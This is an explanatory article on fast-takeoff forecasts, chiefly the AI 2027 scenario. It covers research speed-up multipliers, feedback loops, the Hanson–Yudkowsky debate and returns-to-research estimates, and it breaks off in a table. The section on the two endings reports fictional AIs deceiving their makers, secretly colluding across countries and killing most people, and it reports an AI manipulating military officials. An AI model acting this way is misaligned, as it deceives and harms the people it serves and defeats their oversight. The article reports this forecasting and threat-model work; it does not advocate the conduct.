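# Fast-takeoff scenarios such as AI 2027: automated AI research, robots and industrial expansion

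## What is a fast takeoff?

An AI *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far above it. A takeoff is fast if it takes months or a few years. In the wiki entry *AI Takeoff* on the forum LessWrong, a "soft" takeoff is one that lasts years or decades, so a takeoff of a few years could be called either fast or soft.

Fast-takeoff scenarios describe such a period in concrete detail. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Two processes drive the scenario. The first is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress accelerates because AIs do the research that produces better AIs. It ends in *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The second is an *industrial explosion*,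 in which physical production accelerates because automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland places the first in 2027 and the second in 2028.

### How long it lasts and how soon it starts

Takeoff speed is about how long the transition takes once AI reaches roughly human level, while *timelines* are about when AI reaches that level. Someone can expect human-level AI in 2050 and still think that superintelligence would follow within months, though people often confuse the two questions. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, but leaves open whether the necessary AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

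In *Takeoff Forecast*, a technical supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) separate the two questions by assuming that a *superhuman coder* (SC) exists in March 2027. An SC is an AI that can do the best engineer's coding work faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. Their median estimate of the time from SC to ASI is about one year if nobody trains on more computing power than before. Their 80% interval for ASI runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, so even with the start date fixed, they gave at least a one-in-ten chance that better software alone would not produce ASI this century.

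The scenario's starting date was less firm than its title suggests. According to a note its creators added in November 2025, 2027 was their single most likely year at publication, and their median estimates were somewhat later. If 2027 turns out to be too early, that is evidence against their timelines, but by itself it is little evidence of how long a takeoff would last. The two questions are related in one way, because AIs that are still below human level can already speed up research, which brings the starting date closer.

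### Compute and algorithms

AI gets better in two ways. Companies use more computing power ("compute") to train and run their models, and researchers find better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same compute. "Algorithms" here includes training methods, data and entirely new approaches, such as the switch from game-playing systems to large language models.

Forecasters combine the two into a quantity called *effective compute*. If a new training method halves the compute needed for a given level of performance, effective compute doubles even if the number of chips stays the same. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, defined "AI progress runs three times faster" to mean that effective compute grows three times as fast.

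*AI 2027* attributes about half of current AI progress to algorithms. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's text for general readers, gives the same share for the period since 2020 in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten. This estimate is rough because, although researchers can measure how much the cost of matching an old model has fallen, it is much harder to quantify the effect of an algorithm that lets a model do something no earlier model could do, however much was spent.

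### Three different speed-ups

Claims about how much AI speeds up AI research use at least three different measures, and the results can differ by a factor of thirty or more for the same company in the same week.

*Labour uplift* is how much more a researcher or engineer gets done with AI. It is usually the largest of the three measures. The *AI R&D progress multiplier* is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than they would with humans only. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by comparing a leading AI company with a hypothetical twin whose staff may not use post-2024 AIs to speed up their research. Neither company adds significant compute. If the twin needs five weeks to make the algorithmic progress that the company makes in one, the multiplier is 5. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. The *overall pace of progress* counts compute as well as algorithms.

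The multiplier is smaller than the labour uplift because research involves a lot of waiting. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superhuman coders would make the coding part of AI research about 100 times faster. But researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, work out what the results mean and decide what to try next. Deciding what to try next takes *research taste*, the skill of choosing which questions to study and which experiments to run, and a superhuman coder need not have much of it. Allowing for all this, they estimate a multiplier of only 5, which they call a guess. Much of the gain comes from using faster coding to get more out of scarce chips, by catching bugs before an experiment starts, stopping a failed run early, or finding a smaller experiment that answers the same question.

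The multiplier in turn shrinks on its way to becoming overall progress, because it applies only to algorithms. Suppose that compute and algorithms each supplied half of past progress, and call the old total 1 per year. Now algorithms improve 10 times faster while compute grows as before:

- algorithms: 0.5 × 10 = 5
- compute: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- total: 5.5

A tenfold multiplier therefore makes overall AI progress 5.5 times faster. If compute keeps growing, the total for any multiplier *m* is (1 + *m*) / 2. Astral Codex Ten gives exactly 5 for the tenfold case because Alexander holds compute constant, which removes the 0.5 that compute growth contributes. With the superhuman coder, coding is 100 times faster and algorithms improve 5 times faster, so by the same formula overall AI progress is 3 times faster.

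The result depends on the equal split. If algorithms had supplied only a third of past progress, a multiplier of 10 would give a total of 4, and if they had supplied two thirds, it would give 7. The calculation also assumes that the two sources are independent. Some critics think that many algorithmic advances are adaptations to larger amounts of compute. If so, much faster progress in algorithms cannot last long while the stock of chips grows at its old rate.

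A high multiplier makes research reach its limits sooner but doesn't remove them. It measures speed relative to unaided humans, who would themselves run into diminishing returns. *AI 2027* illustrates this with the cost of training a model of the class of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 system. If ordinary research halved this cost every year, a multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have exhausted the possible savings after 5 to 10 halvings, the AIs would exhaust them in 18 to 37 days.

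### Doubling times

Growth this quick is easier to picture in terms of its *doubling time*, the time a quantity takes to double. A factory complex might start with 100 robots that build more robots. Their number could double every 12 months. Alternatively, the first doubling could take 12 months, the next 6, the next 3, and so on, because each new generation of robots is better at building robots.

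| Robots | Months elapsed, constant doubling time | Months elapsed, doubling time halves each round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 12 | 12 |
| 400 | 24 | 18 |
| 800 | 36 | 21 |
| 1,600 | 48 | 22.5 |
| 3,200 | 60 | 23.25 |

The middle column shows ordinary exponential growth, like compound interest. If *y* is the number of robots, then dy/dt = *m·y*, and the doubling time stays at about 0.69/*m* however large *y* becomes. In the right-hand column, each robot also becomes more productive as the stock grows, so dy/dt = *k·y²*. The two columns match for the first year. After that, the times in the right-hand column approach 24 months but never pass it, so the formula implies infinitely many robots by the end of the second year. In any real process something runs out first, so a claim that growth will accelerate can only apply to a limited period.

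In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson finds a third pattern in history, in which growth jumps from one steady rate to another. For most of the seven millennia before the Industrial Revolution, world output doubled about every 900 years. Within a few centuries, the doubling time fell to around 15 years and began to settle there, making growth about 60 times faster.

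Binder's industrial explosion also starts with a jump in the growth rate. Physical output now takes decades to double, and with full automation it would double about once a year. That rate stays constant because the calculation uses American production methods from 2017 and allows no new inventions. Binder expects the rate to climb further once a vast population of AIs starts improving the technology. In this literature, "explosion" can mean either a much shorter doubling time or one that keeps shrinking.

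### The feedback loops

In each feedback loop behind a fast takeoff, AIs improve something that then produces more or better AI. The loops differ mainly in how much has to be built before the improvement takes effect.

The quickest loop is **better software**, which is also the only one that needs nothing beyond computers. AIs find better algorithms, and the company uses those algorithms to train better AIs on the chips it already owns. If this loop were strong enough to run by itself, the result would be a *software-only intelligence explosion*, in which AIs keep improving while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on this loop because a company can use a new algorithm almost immediately, while new hardware takes a long time to produce in quantity.

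**Better chip designs** come next. The design work also happens on computers, but a design is useless until the chips have been made in a fabrication plant and installed in a data centre. Making **more chips** requires larger-scale construction of new fabrication plants, data centres and the power stations to run them.

The widest loop is **more factories and robots**, which covers the physical economy that all the other loops depend on: mines, steel, machine tools, electricity and the machines that do the work. Factories can already double physical capital within weeks or months, Hanson explains in Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, but nobody can manufacture workers that fast, and extra machines are of little use without people to run them. If factories could make substitutes for almost all human workers, this limit would disappear, and Hanson thinks standard growth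 theory makes it plausible that the economy would then double every month or so. That is about twelve times faster than Binder's estimate, which is based on data about what American industries buy from one another.

How the loops interact matters as much as how strong each one is. In a sceptical view that Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten, slightly smarter AIs automate slightly more of the economy, including the chip factories, which makes slightly smarter AIs possible. Each cycle has to wait for construction and regulatory approval, so takeoff lasts decades. In *AI 2027*, the software loop nearly reaches superintelligence before the physical loops have progressed much. Superintelligent AIs then begin automating a world that still looks much as it did a year earlier. Whether software can get that far ahead with a nearly fixed supply of chips is probably the largest disagreement about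 fast takeoff.

### Where the idea came from

The mathematician I. J. Good stated the core argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument tacitly relies on repetition, with each AI designing a successor that is a better designer than itself. The argument doesn't determine how long each step takes.

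In late 2008, Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had a long exchange of blog posts centred on the speed of takeoff, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as a book. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign its own mind would have an extraordinary advantage. Hanson summarises this view in *Foom Debate, Again* as the claim that a cheap, obscure project in a basement might become powerful enough to take over the world in something like a weekend. Yudkowsky reasoned that a process that feeds its gains back into itself should either fizzle out or explode, and that a pace comfortable for humans would be a coincidence. This doesn't quite follow mathematically, because money reinvested at 2% a year also feeds its gains back into itself, yet it grows slowly.

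In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson replied by asking whether anything similar had happened before. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, and then led a team that tried it. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of the funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that good tools take thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed the important factor, which was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next improvement.

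Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected an explosion. Hanson's version was spread across the whole economy and driven by factories that make substitutes for workers. *AI 2027* combines elements of both versions. Yudkowsky's loop comes first, though it runs inside one of the world's largest companies and takes about a year, and Hanson's follows.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats Paul Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds as the successor to the 2008 debate. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put numbers on the gradual view by defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, which would still be very fast by historical standards.

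Tom Davidson reached a similar conclusion in 2023 in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In Davidson's model, AI capabilities rise continuously with training compute and work on algorithms, but the takeoff is still fast. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the model, AIs go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year.

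In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the argument to a much larger audience with an essay series called "Situational Awareness". He thought human-level AI was plausible by 2027 and that a fast takeoff could follow, with hundreds of millions of automated researchers compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

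## What happens in AI 2027 and similar scenarios?

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month through 2027 and then year by year to 2030. Its competitors, including a Chinese company named DeepCent, are three to nine months behind. Much of the plot is about spies, politicians and AIs whose goals differ from those of their makers. The underlying chain of causes starts with AIs writing code and ends with factories covering much of the planet, and the scenario gives a number for almost every step.

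### From coding to superintelligence

OpenBrain decides early to build AIs that are good at AI research. Coding is the easiest part to train, because a computer can check whether a program works and the company can train on its own large codebase. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 has raised the AI R&D progress multiplier to 1.5, and later versions raise it to 2. In January 2027 a successor, Agent-2, raises it to 3. Agent-2 designs and runs experiments almost as well as the best humans, but its research taste is only at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists. Each human researcher now manages a team of AIs.

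Two inventions in March 2027 lead to Agent-3. One lets the model reason by feeding its internal state directly back into itself, which could carry over a thousand times more information from one step to the next than text does. Today's language models work through long problems by writing text to themselves. Each word fragment holds only about 17 bits of information, while the network's internal state consists of thousands of numbers.

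The other invention is a better way to train a model on its own best work. OpenBrain lets the model use a lot of computing power on a problem, with long reasoning, many copies and extra tools. It keeps the good answers, trains a new model to reach them quickly with less computing power, and repeats the process with that model. The Go program AlphaGo learned in a similar way. Early versions of the method work mainly in mathematics and coding, where answers are clearly right or wrong. By 2027 the scenario's models can rate answers well enough for the method to work on vaguer tasks too.

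Agent-3 is the scenario's superhuman coder. OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. That equals the coding output of 1.5 million such coders, but the multiplier on AI research progress only rises from 3 to 4, because experiments still take time and chips, and each additional coder helps less than the one before.

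The multiplier reaches 10 by June because OpenBrain uses its spare coders to build practice environments for research taste, which is hard to train because feedback is slow and examples are few. In one exercise, a thousand copies get a few hundred chips, an internet connection and some research problems, and the training rewards them for impressive results. By then, most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute usefully. When one of the best researchers suggests an idea, the AIs often produce a report showing that they tested it three weeks ago. Even so, research would slow by half without the humans. Compute is still growing at its normal speed and has become the main constraint, so OpenBrain stops launching giant new training runs and keeps improving the model it has.

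In August the multiplier reaches 25 and OpenBrain has a *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR), which does all the cognitive work of the best human AI researchers, faster and in many copies. By September 300,000 copies of a new model, Agent-4, are running at about 50 times human speed. Each is better at AI research than any human, so together they amount to at least 15 million top researchers. The multiplier is only 50 because, as *AI 2027* explains in a footnote, extra labour adds little once experiments occupy all the available chips. Going much beyond 25 requires choosing better experiments than any human would and learning more from each one.

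| Date | Leading model | Copies | Multiplier | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | not given | 1.5 | 1.25 times normal |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | not given | 3 | 2 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 4 | 2.5 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | 10 | 5.5 times |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | not given | 25 | 13 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 50 | 25.5 times |

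The last column applies the formula (1 + *m*) / 2, with compute growing as before.

If each multiplier holds until the next date in the table, OpenBrain makes about 5 years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress from January to August 2027, and about 17 more from September to December. So the scenario works only if algorithms can still improve by as much as roughly two decades of human research would improve them, while running on much the same chips. Agent-4 is already approaching the limits of its design by September, so most of those improvements have to come from a new design.

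In November, Agent-4 completes the new design, Agent-5, by studying how neural networks work internally. Ordinary training changes a network in small steps and can get stuck on a mediocre solution. It also tends to produce messy rules of thumb, which is why language models do arithmetic less reliably than a pocket calculator. Agent-4 learns to read these mechanisms and rewrites many of them as cleaner procedures. This research needs a lot of thought but relatively little computing, so it suits a company with plenty of AI labour and too few chips. It is one of the most speculative steps in the scenario, since nobody has improved a leading model much this way.

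OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August, an AI vastly better than any human at AI research in November, and artificial superintelligence in December. The gaps shrink from five months to three and then to one. AI 2027 estimates that the events of that year could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

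### From superintelligence to factories

At the beginning of 2028, the superintelligence has transformed OpenBrain but not the physical world. In the version where the race continues, an arms race gets construction going. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones for factories and laboratories, waive the usual red tape there and let AI act as central planner. Investors put in trillions of dollars.

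Humans build the first robot factories because there aren't yet robots to do it. People who have lost their jobs move to the zones for very high pay, and Agent-5 instructs them in every detail of construction through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses.

The other shortcut is to convert existing factories. *AI 2027* estimates that the United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. The scenario models this on the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. It assumes the conversion would go about five times faster than it did then, on the grounds that a million superintelligences could supervise every worker and track every delivery. *AI 2027* describes this speed as a reasonable guess, but a very uncertain one.

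By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million robots a month. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. A million a month is about 18 times the combined 2025 rate, although the scenario's figure also includes autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment.

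Some of the new capacity makes weapons or consumer goods, but most of it is used to build more capacity. Without inputs from the human economy, the robot economy would double in about a year, an estimate that starts from how quickly car factories produce their own weight in cars. In the story it grows faster, because it can buy materials and machinery from the human economy and take over existing equipment. This helps most at the start. Later the robot economy needs more than the human economy can supply, but by then it makes more of its own inputs.

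The zones are full by late 2029, so governments open new ones around the world. By early 2030, factories and robots have filled those too, along with large parts of the ocean, and the only space left is where people live.

The figures for this last stretch are hard to reconcile. According to the scenario's notes, growth becomes about 1.5 orders of magnitude (roughly 30 times) faster than in an economy that doubles every twenty years, which gives a doubling time of seven or eight months. Robot output would then rise a little more than threefold between the end of 2028 and early 2030, to between three and four million a month. That would be a very large industry, but far too small to fill the zones of several continents and much of the sea. Filling them would require the doubling time to drop to weeks during 2029. The scenario's creators think such speeds may eventually be possible, since some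 plants and insects multiply that fast, but nothing in the story explains how the robot economy reaches them within a year.

### The two endings

In October 2027, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide what to do with Agent-4, which seems to be working against its makers. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's aims, and the American and Chinese AIs secretly make a deal. In mid-2030, when the AIs no longer need people, they kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

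In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a less capable model whose reasoning humans can read. The multiplier falls from 70 to 20, and the government makes up for the lost speed by giving OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power. Superintelligence that obeys humans arrives in April 2028, and the committee ends up with enormous power.

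AI 2027's race and slowdown endings have very different outcomes for humanity, but the takeoff is nearly the same in both. The slowdown delays superintelligence by only about four months. In the slowdown ending, robot production is on course to reach a million a month by mid-2028, earlier than in the race ending.

### How likely its creators thought it was

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested thinking of the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least this quickly. The chance that they would follow this particular story is much smaller, because any of its many details could turn out differently.

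Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing the scenario. The others had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s and expected the economy to automate more slowly than in the story. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman coder alone was 2030. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely single year and, Alexander admits, because changing it would have been annoying.

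Their confidence also falls later in the story. Up to the end of 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI starts to change those trends. The group has also run more than 30 rounds of a four-hour exercise in which participants simulate the development of advanced AI. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* explains that each round begins in April 2027 because this is the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". From then on governments may take extreme measures. In some rounds China invades Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. Most rounds still end with superintelligence, but this is weak evidence for a fast takeoff, since participants start with a superhuman coder and research that is already accelerating.

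*AI 2027* got so much attention partly because of Kokotajlo's forecasting record. His 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* predicted models that reason step by step in text, American restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Some of its other predictions were wrong, including a wave of AI-generated propaganda. The successful forecasts are a reason to trust the early part of *AI 2027*, which uses a similar method. They are much weaker evidence for the scenario's account of 2028, which depends on how fast a superintelligence could build factories.

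### AI 2040 and other scenarios

The AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, on 9 July 2026. It has six authors, including Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments intervene and delay superintelligence by ten years. Without the intervention, it would have come in 2030. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describe the aim as replacing a race with roughly a decade of slower, more open development, which would leave time to make the AIs safe and keep power from concentrating in a few hands.

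In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries declare their computing infrastructure and the whole world stops training new models, resuming only after long negotiations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China then move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can inspect, and from the early 2030s they raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as able as the most brilliant humans. Those AIs spend several years working on how to make more powerful systems safe, and the intelligence explosion begins in 2040.

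Plan A reverses the order of events in *AI 2027*. Physical production takes off years before superintelligence exists, with millions to billions of AIs at the level of top humans doing the planning and design. A reader's comment on the announcement quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. That is about 70% a year, or a doubling every 16 months, even though governments limit robot production. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan also confines AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all participating countries monitor. The AI Futures Project evidently thinks an industrial explosion needs a huge number of very capable AIs, but not superintelligent ones. If that is right, the industrial expansion in *AI 2027* could still happen in some form even if AI software stalled at human level.

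The plan also depends on the view that clever algorithms wouldn't quickly make up for a severe shortage of chips, a view held even by these forecasters, who are best known for predicting a fast takeoff. They estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. In *AI 2027*, a company with about a fifth of the world's AI compute goes from superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months.

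*A history of the future 2025 2040* covers fifteen years, compared with five in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project cites it as an example of the kind of alternative scenario it would pay $2,500 for. Its AI companies stay private and keep much of their freedom, whereas in *AI 2027* OpenBrain comes under government oversight in October 2027. Readers disagreed about whether the companies could stay this independent once robots became a military force. One argument was that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic might in effect replace the American government, because they would control the robots. The counterargument was that politicians are good at recognising threats to their power, and that there are several AI companies but only one government. *AI 2027* largely avoids this problem because the government steps in before the robots arrive.

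Robots matter most from the start in *Android Dreams* (2025), an essay by a robotics engineer who had worked on Tesla's Optimus humanoid. It predicts that AI-controlled robots will account for half of world GDP by 2045. The engineer's announcement of the essay, reposted in *AI for robots future predictions*, predicts that robots will reach general intelligence in 2031 and outnumber humans in 2045. That leaves 14 years between robots that can do general work and robots that dominate the economy, compared with about two years in *AI 2027*.

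Even the slower forecast requires rapid growth. At a million robots a month, making eight billion would take more than 650 years. Starting from Epoch AI's figures for 2025, robot output would have to double about every year and a half for two decades. *Android Dreams* and *AI 2027* therefore both rely on sustained exponential growth in manufacturing and differ mainly in the doubling time.

### What the chain assumes

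The sequence in *AI 2027* needs all of the following to be true. If a later assumption fails, the earlier steps can still happen.

1. AIs learn to do all of the best engineers' coding work, on real projects as well as on tests, and cheaply enough for a company to run hundreds of thousands of copies.
2. A vast increase in coding labour speeds up research several times over, even though the supply of chips grows no faster than before.
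3. Training can give AIs better research taste than any human has, despite slow feedback on which research choices were good.
4. Roughly two decades' worth of better algorithms remain to be found, and they run on the chips available in 2027.
5. An AI that is superhuman at AI research can become superhuman at everything else within a month or two, including engineering and running factories, with little practical experience.
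6. No government or company stops the process or slows it by more than a few months.
7. With AI planning and human hands, industry can switch to making robots about five times faster than it switched to making weapons in the Second World War.
8. Robots become able to do practically all physical work, including mining, construction and making more robots.
9. Energy, raw materials and land keep up with an economy that doubles in a year or less, and people let it expand.

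## How could AI research by AIs speed itself up?

AI research by AIs speeds itself up if each software improvement adds more research labour than the next improvement needs. This depends on how useful the extra labour is and how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

### What researchers do and what AIs take over first

Most AI research repeats the same few steps. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn faster if it saw easy texts before hard ones. The researcher designs a test, chooses a model size, writes the code, runs the experiment on some of the company's chips and reads the results. A small improvement might be luck, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so the researcher then decides whether to use more chips on a bigger test.

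AIs take over the coding first. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) describes other steps that AIs learn early, including reproducing published results, adapting existing models to new tasks, and writing *kernels*, the low-level code that maps operations such as matrix multiplication onto a chip. Writing kernels suits AIs particularly well because it is easy to measure whether a new kernel runs faster. Much of the rest of a researcher's day consists of jobs that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments.

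AIs develop research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, later than coding skill, but it becomes more valuable as coding gets faster. For example, a company's chips might be able to run 100 experiments a month, of which 5 lead to an improvement. If AIs write the code twice as fast, the company still gets about 5 improvements because its chips are already fully used, but if they choose experiments twice as well, it gets 10.

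The AI Futures Project adopted this order in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a successor to the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. In the model's fastest simulated takeoffs, better research taste alone is usually enough to keep progress accelerating. This requires AIs' taste to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find.

Clark puts more weight on engineering. In this account, the field mostly advances when people scale up a working system, fix what breaks and scale it up again. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, are rare. AIs with little originality could therefore still improve their successors, though more slowly than AIs with new insights. If Clark is right, the loop can start before AIs have good research taste, but we still don't know how fast it can go once there is enough automated engineering work to use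 every available chip.

### Copies, speed and shared memory

Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the company can use the same chips to run many copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that a company could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading model of the time, each producing about ten words a second, and predicted that the number would reach many millions within a few years.

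*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of an AI research workforce from the amount of text it could produce. OpenAI has enough chips to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which is one working day for a human. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives a workforce of 20 million AI researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of human researchers the leading companies employ.

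This assumes that an AI as good as an expert costs no more to run than current models, but it might cost much more at first. Forethought considers that an AI might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand people, and the company would have to make the AIs cheaper to run before it had a large advantage in labour.

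The company can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. This helps when each step depends on the one before, because one researcher who thinks ten times faster can finish those steps sooner than ten researchers working at normal speed.

AIs can also share what they learn more easily than people can. A new employee needs months to pick up what colleagues already know. Copies of a model all use the same trained network, so anything the company adds to it is immediately available to every copy. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain retrains Agent-2 every day on data that the previous day's version generated. But identical copies may have the same blind spots and try the same ideas, so a million of them could be less useful than a million different people.

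### How the labour produces better AIs

One example of the loop in *AI 2027* is synthetic data. OpenBrain uses AIs to write large amounts of training material, filters it for quality and trains Agent-2 on what remains. A better model can write and check better material for its successor. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, so AI companies will need a substitute. The loop still depends on people at this stage, since OpenBrain also pays them billions of dollars to record themselves solving long tasks.

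Another example is amplification and distillation, the method used to train Agent-3. Each new model learns to produce quickly the answers that the previous model took a long time to find. The new model therefore starts out more capable, and it finds better answers when it also takes a long time.

Training a leading model can take three months or more, which would slow the feedback loop if every improvement required a new model. Continual training, as with Agent-2 in AI 2027, shortens this cycle. Researchers at Forethought think training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, because a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, if training became 30 times more efficient, the company could finish in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful model.

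All of these methods work best when AIs can check their results quickly. AI research suits them because an AI can change a training method and measure whether the resulting model is better. Chan and colleagues point out that progress in biology may depend more on slow and expensive experiments. The loop could therefore produce superhuman AI researchers well before it produces AIs that are superhuman at everything else.

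### The condition for acceleration

Forethought illustrates the condition with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs need only a month and a half and progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months and progress slows down. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if the research needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, since the workforce also doubles each time.

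To put this more generally, let *S* be software efficiency and *I* be all the research done so far, and suppose that *S* grows in proportion to *I* to the power *r*. The exponent *r* is called the *returns to research*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The time each doubling takes follows in three steps:

1. To double *S*, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last.
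2. The number of AI researchers is proportional to *S*, so the workforce is twice as large as it was during the last doubling.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

The factor is about 0.71 for *r* = 2, exactly 1 for *r* = 1 and about 1.35 for *r* = 0.7. If the first doubling takes six months, the next few take:

| Doubling | Months if *r* = 2 | Months if *r* = 1 | Months if *r* = 0.7 |
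|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2nd | 4.2 | 6 | 8.1 |
| 3rd | 3.0 | 6 | 10.9 |
| 4th | 2.1 | 6 | 14.6 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 6 | 19.7 |
| All five (32-fold gain) | 16.9 | 30 | 59.3 |

A fast takeoff is possible even if *r* is below 1. Replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AIs speeds up research immediately, and *r* only determines whether the pace then rises or falls. Forethought estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and suggested that full automation might cut this to a month or two. If the doubling time started at one month and *r* were 0.7, software would still become about 30 times as efficient in the first ten months.

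An *r* slightly above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff either. With *r* = 1.07, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 96% as long as the last. Progress would become twice as fast only after about 15 doublings, when software would be some 40,000 times more efficient.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* from what human researchers have achieved, before AIs do any of the research. If software efficiency and research both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research. Forethought gives a rough example for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became about 28% more efficient per year on large problems, while American computing jobs and degrees grew by about 7% per year. This gives an *r* of 4, though Forethought warns that the figure is especially unreliable.

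The approach comes from economics. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed more and more research to keep up the same rate of progress. *r* can still be far above 1 in such fields, so the finding does not rule out an intelligence explosion, though it is sometimes used as an argument against one. Tom Davidson estimated that *r* has been about 7 for computer hardware, and about 5 for AI chips from 2006 to 2022. Forethought thinks these figures may be somewhat too high. The figures are also based on research spending, which covers equipment as well as people.

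For AI software, the estimates are much closer to 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by Epoch AI, used the number of papers in a field as a measure of research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compared the growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with the growth in staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold. Tadepalli also lists an estimate from Davidson and Houlden's 2025 study for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

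| Field | Central *r* | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (training) | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
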